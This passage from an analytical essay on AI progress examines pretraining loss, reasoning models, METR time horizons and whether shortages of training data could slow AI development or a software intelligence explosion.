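GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, so more pretraining still worked. But o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had already gained 15.5 points without any change in loss, and o3 added another 6.5 soon afterwards. Chips were scarce, and reinforcement learning was the better use of them. GPT-4.5 might have done better with more text, but these figures don't show whether it would have.

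### Abilities rose while loss was nearly flat

Kaplan's figures are also good evidence against the premise that machine learning improves mainly through more data, if "data" means text for pretraining. Because o1 and o3 have almost the same loss as GPT-4o, they probably started from the same pretrained model or a very similar one. If so, almost all of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from later training and from letting the model reason before it answers. The later training still used data, but this consisted of problems with checkable answers, not more text from the web.

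Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

The gains look larger when researchers measure the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and records how long each task takes a human programmer. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates:

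| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

GPT-5.2 had an estimated time horizon of about six hours, half that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months later, in February 2026. GPT-5.2's time horizon was about 90 times GPT-4's, although the two models had nearly the same loss. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, loss had fallen by 0.08, but the time horizon had grown only eightfold.

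Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had also sped up. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on each measure of capabilities and checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, best described Epoch AI's capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a combined index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

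Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress accelerated mostly involve mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Other abilities may have improved more slowly.

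How much progress sped up also depends on the scale. To combine different mathematics tests, Epoch AI assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, one extra unit of ability raises its chance to 73%, and a second unit raises it to 88%. These two steps are equal on this formula's scale. Another formula could space them differently and give a different rate of acceleration, but newer models would still solve problems that older ones could not.

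The timing doesn't match exactly either. A separate analysis by Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1. Whatever the cause, the best score has kept rising, from about 145 in March 2025 to about 159 in March 2026.

### Whether the tests exaggerate progress

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Even 5 hours would be 75 times GPT-4's time horizon. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that winter, said that its newly enlarged set of tasks was already nearly too easy to measure further progress. By November METR was using a broader index, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that measurement was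 getting harder as capabilities rose.

A more serious doubt is whether success on such tests carries over to ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that test designers favour clear tasks that a program can mark, while real work is much messier. He compares forecasts based on METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

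Naam's evidence is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extend METR's trend for years, though he had little data from Anthropic. It doesn't suggest that progress has stalled. The task lengths he reports were growing, and he still calls AI's real-world abilities impressive.

### The fall in loss in 2026

OpenAI published its loss record on 22 November 2026. It reported losses on its own code because it relies most on those losses to track its pretraining progress.

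Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and GPT-5.2 was still close to that level. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

Cotra and Denain of METR fitted a trend in which the yearly fall in loss rose about sevenfold in February 2026, from 0.022 to 0.156. OpenAI had released figures for 13 models, and Cotra and Denain left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, gives the acceleration as between four and ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

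The breakthroughs in mathematics began at 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

Scaling laws predict that progress will slow gradually if compute and data grow steadily. The measured acceleration therefore means that compute grew unusually fast, OpenAI's methods or data improved a lot, or the measurement was flawed.

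### Whether the break in the trend is real

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Scaling Paradox*, worries that the shape of the curve in OpenAI's figures is an artefact of how it was measured. The commentary on the figures describes this as unlikely but possible.

Another concern is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens in 2024, when it released GPT-4o with a larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new method needs 3% fewer tokens for the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91/0.97, or about 0.938 per token. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of 0.034, although the published figures show only 0.006.

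If OpenAI did not correct for the change, its pretraining may have improved more in 2024 than the curve shows. The change happened too early to explain the steep fall in 2026. Reporting loss per byte of text instead of per token would avoid the problem, as Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested.

The choice of code could matter too. A newer OpenAI model may have trained on more code that resembles the company's own, and the held-out sample may include code that earlier models helped write. Either would lower the loss without making the model much better at anything else.

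Two results make it unlikely that this explains the whole fall. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's sample, splitting the text the same way, and reported a loss of 0.819. That is well below GPT-4.5's loss and close to GPT-5.6 Sol's, though Microsoft presumably had much less of OpenAI's code to train on. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear and Anthropic measures loss on different data.

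### Delayed research and delayed compute

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and compute, and a smaller part of it to automation, although it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

OpenAI may have postponed improvements to pretraining in 2025, when it was short of chips and reinforcement learning offered gains for less compute. Its large data centre in Abilene, Texas, had just opened when the publication Transformer described the shortage that autumn, and OpenAI's chief executive had promised more than a million chips by the end of the year. If the company waited for those chips, several years' worth of pretraining improvements could have arrived within a few months. Researchers at Epoch AI also expected further gains from post-training to need more compute, which would make larger pretraining runs attractive again.

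On this view, the rate of 0.156 a year is temporary and reflects catching up. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 between March 2023 and November 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, which is slower than the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 but well above zero. The fast rate could continue if AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI thinks this could bring many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

A shortage of public text is a poor explanation for the flat years, because it should have affected Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Anthropic had access to much the same public web, yet its models' loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's hardly moved. The two curves use different test data, so they can't show which company had the better pretrained model.

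### Why broader measures show no break

Scores on general tests did not speed up at the same time, though they might have if pretraining suddenly improved so much faster. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich say that neither Epoch AI's capabilities index nor METR's own index shows a break then.

Techkoll reports the suggestion that models also differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this respect at some times and mainly in pretraining at others. Both indices let a model write at length, so unlike loss, they reflect both kinds of improvement. They could therefore rise steadily while the main source of progress changed.

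METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. It could be tested by checking whether OpenAI's models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then quickly in 2026, on questions that allow only very short answers. Kaplan's remark that better pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out fits this explanation.

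The overall trend also combines companies that sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running comment thread that began that year, breaks Epoch AI's index down by developer. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, from a slightly higher starting rate. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may have done so later simply because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning after OpenAI.

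METR, by contrast, thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the recent speedup at Anthropic. It investigated inside the company and estimated that the recent pace of improvement was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. With public models alone, thezvi accepts, one could argue that there was a single jump and the pace otherwise did not change.

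Neither explanation requires a new supply of human text, but they lead to different forecasts. Introducing reinforcement learning produces a one-time gain, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep speeding it up.

### How much text the 2026 models used

The results of 2026 contradict the strongest version of the peak-data claim, that by the end of 2024 pretraining could no longer improve models. Abilities improved throughout the period, and the loss of OpenAI's models then fell faster than at any time since GPT-4. Sutskever's narrower prediction was more accurate. For about a year after his talk, most of OpenAI's progress came from reasoning and reinforcement learning, but pretraining then became a major source of improvement again.

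None of this shows how much new data the latest models needed. OpenAI's post gives no figures for training data, and a lower loss could come from more text, better text, synthetic data, more compute or better methods. A shortage of data may have slowed some developers without stopping them.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, half the size of Qwen3's dataset. But Patel and Han say that frontier models train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter. At 100 times the ratio, the same compute would train a model of about 91 billion parameters on about 180 trillion tokens. That is more than Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate of all the distinct usable text, so the model would have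 to repeat text or use synthetic data.

Patel and Han also wrote in September 2026 that if synthetic data could not effectively enlarge a dataset, the main driver of pretraining progress would stall, though they had no particular reason to expect this. They credit better data with most of the gains in pretraining efficiency from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's figures, published ten weeks later, show no stall. Its researchers may have found enough good data, or made up for a lack of it with compute and better methods. The company has not said which.

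## Where a shortage of data could still slow AI

Developers have very little data on some kinds of work, even if they never run short of text. People rarely record how they run a company or repair a pipe. A drug trial takes years to give a result, and nobody can quickly check whether a ten-year research plan was a good one. Models have improved most where text is abundant or a program can check the answers, so work that lacks both is the strongest remaining case for a data limit.

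### Work that leaves few records

Robotics is short of data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the hardware can already do useful work. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but robots trained on them still can't handle complex, open-ended tasks.

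Nobody knows how many hours would be enough, but self-driving cars give some idea. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with the company's supervised driving software, and that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours for Tesla and 7 million for Waymo. Tesla probably doesn't train on most of those miles, but it has had access to perhaps a hundred times as much driving experience as robot developers have for all tasks combined.

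A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but a fairer comparison also counts the 90,000 or so waking hours before that, which taught them how objects and people move. Tesla's fleet has still driven for about 3,700 times as long as that total. The LessWrong post attributes much of this gap to the car's computer, which has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 billion parameters. A small model needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance.

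Management and negotiation have even less usable data. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the web contains plenty of advice about such work but hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. He compares training a model to run a company from what people have written about companies to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

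Reinforcement learning would need many attempts at each task, often hundreds or thousands. If raising money from investors takes three months, making 1,000 attempts one after another would take 250 years. Running them in parallel would require 1,000 companies willing to let an inexperienced AI try.

Developers can pay people to build practice environments instead. Reed cites the supplier Mechanize, where one engineer spends about a week building each environment, which targets one observed failure of a frontier model. At that rate, 2,000 engineers could build 100,000 environments in about a year. Paying them $300,000 each would cost $600 million, which developers could afford, since it is less than a tenth of what Depue thinks they already spend on outside data. Finding the experts is harder. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several frontier developers, told the news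 site Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world", meaning people skilled at finding ways to attack a model.

### Forethought's four bottlenecks

Forethought's September 2026 paper *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion (but they will slow it down)* is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research on AI software and each improvement helps speed up the next, without a large increase in compute.

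The first bottleneck Forethought considers is that AI might need millions of worked examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought accepts that current methods need this much data. In its scenario, however, AI first becomes better than people at AI research, and then discovers a way to learn from as little data as people need, or less. Collecting enough data would then be quick. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could wear cameras and record their screens for four months, which adds up to more than 300 years of experience.

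At 40 hours a week, they would record about 700,000 hours, which is less than robot developers have already collected without success. The plan would probably fail with current methods, so it depends on AI finding a better one first.

The second bottleneck is that past progress relied on exponential growth in training data. Forethought replies that better software gets the same abilities from less data, and that researchers can run each new experiment on the same dataset. It concedes that some improvements in method only help with more compute and more data, and that this could be enough to prevent an intelligence explosion. It counts this need for more compute and data as a limit on compute.

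Third, a shortage of high-quality data could slow AI. Developers have improved their data largely by filtering human work or by paying experts to demonstrate what they know. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or by setting problems that are easier to check than to solve. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible.

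Forethought calls the fourth bottleneck a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If AI invents a replacement, the only text about it at first will be what AI has written, and a model that needs many examples to learn will learn the new design less well than the old one. AI could generate more examples, but this would take time and compute.

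Forethought thinks the last two bottlenecks would slow every step by about the same proportion. Steps that would have taken four months and then one month might instead take six months and then six weeks, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought thinks data bottlenecks are unlikely to more than double the length of the explosion.

The equal slowdown is an assumption, though. If the first step took 50% longer and the second took six times as long, both would take six months and there would be no acceleration. This could happen if work far beyond human ability became much harder to check. Forethought says a lack of data might also significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little data showing good research judgement.

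### What children show about learning from little data

Children are evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. They encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). DeepSeek trained its latest model on 33 trillion tokens, or about 26 trillion words, 260,000 times as many. This ratio overstates the difference in efficiency, because the model learned far more facts and languages than any child knows.

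Children also seem to get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age as

odds = c × age^κ

where c depends on the child and the word. If children simply accumulated evidence at a steady rate, κ would be 1. Frank's estimates were between 10.6 and 13.3. With a κ of 11, the odds rise about 7.4-fold between 20 and 24 months, when steady accumulation would raise them only 1.2-fold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

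Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ stayed around 1. The difference between children and models may come from children's brains maturing, or from children using the words they know to work out new ones. Part of it may also come from children's pronunciation improving, since parents could only report words they heard their children say.

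Hartmann's objection that evolution trained the brain in advance is partly right, but evolution can't have stored anything like a trained model in our genes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which is about 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for the frontier, takes up about 5,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Evolution more likely supplied a good learning method, a useful brain structure and drives such as curiosity. These could all help a child learn from little data, and developers would have to find substitutes for them.

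The objection is stronger for skills that people pick up later in life. The LessWrong post describes a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues hid the visual cues in a simple video game, such as what a ladder or a monster looks like. Players took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the altered version. Much of their apparent speed in the original came from what they already knew, whether from evolution or childhood.

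Children get far more data from sight and hearing than from words, but the extra data doesn't explain the gap either. Patel points out that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else.

Another possible explanation is size, because the brain has 100 trillion or more connections and larger models need less data. Under the Chinchilla formula, the smallest amount of data that could give the same loss as a model with the best split between parameters and tokens is smaller by a factor of

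(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 7 with the refitted constants and about 9 with the published ones, even for an infinitely large model. If the formula is roughly right, making current models larger would close very little of the gap.

Humans are proof that a physical system can learn language from 100 million words, but they don't show how to build one or how long that will take. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggests it could require $100 trillion of research on chips and methods. That figure is a guess, but the comparison with children doesn't rule it out. Researchers have been working on the problem for years. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth year of a contest to train the best model on fewer than 100 million words.

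### Whether AI could find a better way to learn

Forethought's central step is more plausible because much of AI research can be checked automatically. In Dwarkesh Podcast's interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, says an AI could practise by training a small model to a target loss as quickly as possible, or by training a game-playing model that learns from its own mistakes. Researchers can also see partial success, such as getting halfway to a goal of halving the training time.

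But success on small problems may not carry over. METR (2026) warns that AI agents might solve many "textbook" or "toy" problems in AI research without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that frontier developers use. Greenblatt thinks the hardest part to check is deciding how to run large experiments that a company can afford to try only a few times. A learning method that works with little data at a small scale might need such experiments.

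Some game-playing programs use extra compute to make up for missing data. EfficientZero V2, released in 2024, learns to predict how a video game behaves and then practises in those predictions. According to the LessWrong post, its median score across a set of Atari games was 1.29 times the human baseline after about two hours of real play. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, a hundredth of the data earlier systems used. Such programs still do badly in games that require long exploration before any reward.

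Progress has been much slower in language. Even if the gains from unlimited repetition, strong weight decay and ensembles multiplied fully at frontier scale, they would make training only about 60 times as data-efficient, while the gap between models and children is 260,000-fold. Epoch AI thinks most past software progress may have come from better data. If so, that progress is weak evidence that AI research will soon make learning itself more efficient. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows how much the data efficiency of training has improved, so it also considers other routes to progress, including models that learn while they work on a task.

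A reader commenting on Forethought's essay suggested that AI might need human-like data efficiency before it could discover how to achieve it. Researchers use a small number of results to keep updating their judgement about which experiments are worth running as the field changes. An AI that learns slowly from small amounts of data might be bad at this. Forethought's partial answer is that AI could compensate with many copies, fast work and vast knowledge, while people handled the parts of the research where data is scarce. That is possible, but nobody has tested it.

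If AI does find a better learning method, Forethought has good reasons to think it would work outside computing. Learning methods often transfer between fields even when trained models do not. AlphaZero's method worked for several games, and the Transformer, designed for text, also handles images and sound. AI could test a new method on very different digital tasks, such as computer games and accounting software, before trying it on physical work.

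### Whether the data would exist

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, gives the case against such a rapid takeover of work. Its main sceptic, Tom Reed, who wrote *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even a perfectly efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. For example, much of what a chip factory's engineers know isn't written down. Reed thinks that if every employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, developers would still need months of recordings and their first attempt would fail. He thinks such delays could add several years.

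Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. An AI inside a data centre can't tell whether it is getting better at politics unless it has real voters to persuade. A simulated market would have to include preferences that people only reveal when someone offers them a product. He mentions a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. Such graders are presumably even less reliable for management.

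Self-driving cars are evidence that a shortage of data can slow AI. The researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that developers can't let a car learn from millions of crashes, the way AlphaZero learned from millions of lost games. Safety precautions slow each round of learning, so progress has taken decades. Even a perfect learner would have to wait for some data. For example, finding out which medicines slow human ageing might take 60 years, because people take that long to age.

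Greenblatt expects less trouble because he thinks AI can learn a new job much as it now learns an unfamiliar program. He estimates that current models can understand a large program in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. He also says models have improved greatly since GPT-4, even at tasks that are hard to check. Patel, who had been sceptical, said after the interview that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case". Patel changed his mind about what is plausible, but neither of them had new data on jobs like running a factory.

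Companies might also refuse to share their data, as the commenter on Depue's essay expects. Forethought thinks AI developers could pay them enough to agree, or train a separate model that only the company can use. But payment could fail, as in Forethought's example of three companies that supply parts of a sandwich and earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, or $3 each if they split it equally. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, and the third company takes $4 of that because the others need it. Each company therefore does better as the only one that refuses. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is, and still guesses that AI would automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

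The two sides in Transformer's article mostly disagree about timing. The optimists expect AI to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the sceptics expect it to take five years, twenty years or longer.

### How likely forecasters think a data limit is

Few forecasters have published a probability that data will hold AI back. In July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "maybe a 10% chance" that a lack of data would interrupt scaling (Henshall, 2023, *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*). Training compute for frontier language models is still growing about fivefold a year, so no such interruption is visible so far. That doesn't show whether 10% was the right number, because an event with a 30% chance also usually fails to happen.

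The 20% estimate that Villalobos and colleagues published in November 2022 covers the period to 2040, so it is too early to judge its accuracy. It also concerns only the growth of training compute, and a developer could keep adding compute while getting less and less from it.

Epoch AI's August 2024 study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, compared four possible limits: data, electricity, chips, and delays in moving information during training. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder, a German news site, reports that 9 × 10²⁹ would have been possible if chip production were the only limit, and that data was the most uncertain of the four.

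For a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, the Chinchilla rule calls for about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the estimated 300 trillion in the stock of public text. Even tripling the supply with images, video and audio would be enough only if those tokens were as useful as text. They probably aren't, so a run of that size would also depend on synthetic data or a better training method.

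Epoch AI has since put less weight on data as a limit. Its *AI in 2030* (September 2025) argues that data can keep growing at its usual rate until 2030. It names other factors as the most credible causes of a change in the trend, including nervous investors, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that larger data centres take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, will take four to five years.

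Amodei's more recent forecast leaves some room for the problems in robotics and management. In February 2026, he put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, according to a summary on the blog gu-log (2026). He gave about 5% to events such as an invasion of Taiwan, and another 5% to the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks nobody can check. In the same Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he called the gap between human and machine learning "a genuine puzzle" that probably doesn't matter, though as the head of an AI company he has an interest in people believing that.

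The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It predicts that compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, about when natural text runs out. If reinforcement learning has not produced broadly useful new abilities by then, scaling that would have taken six years at the earlier pace could take 20 to 25. But slower growth in compute would also make the remaining text last longer, because demand for text would grow more slowly. By the square-root rule, if compute grew 1.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, the text needed would grow about 1.3-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold.
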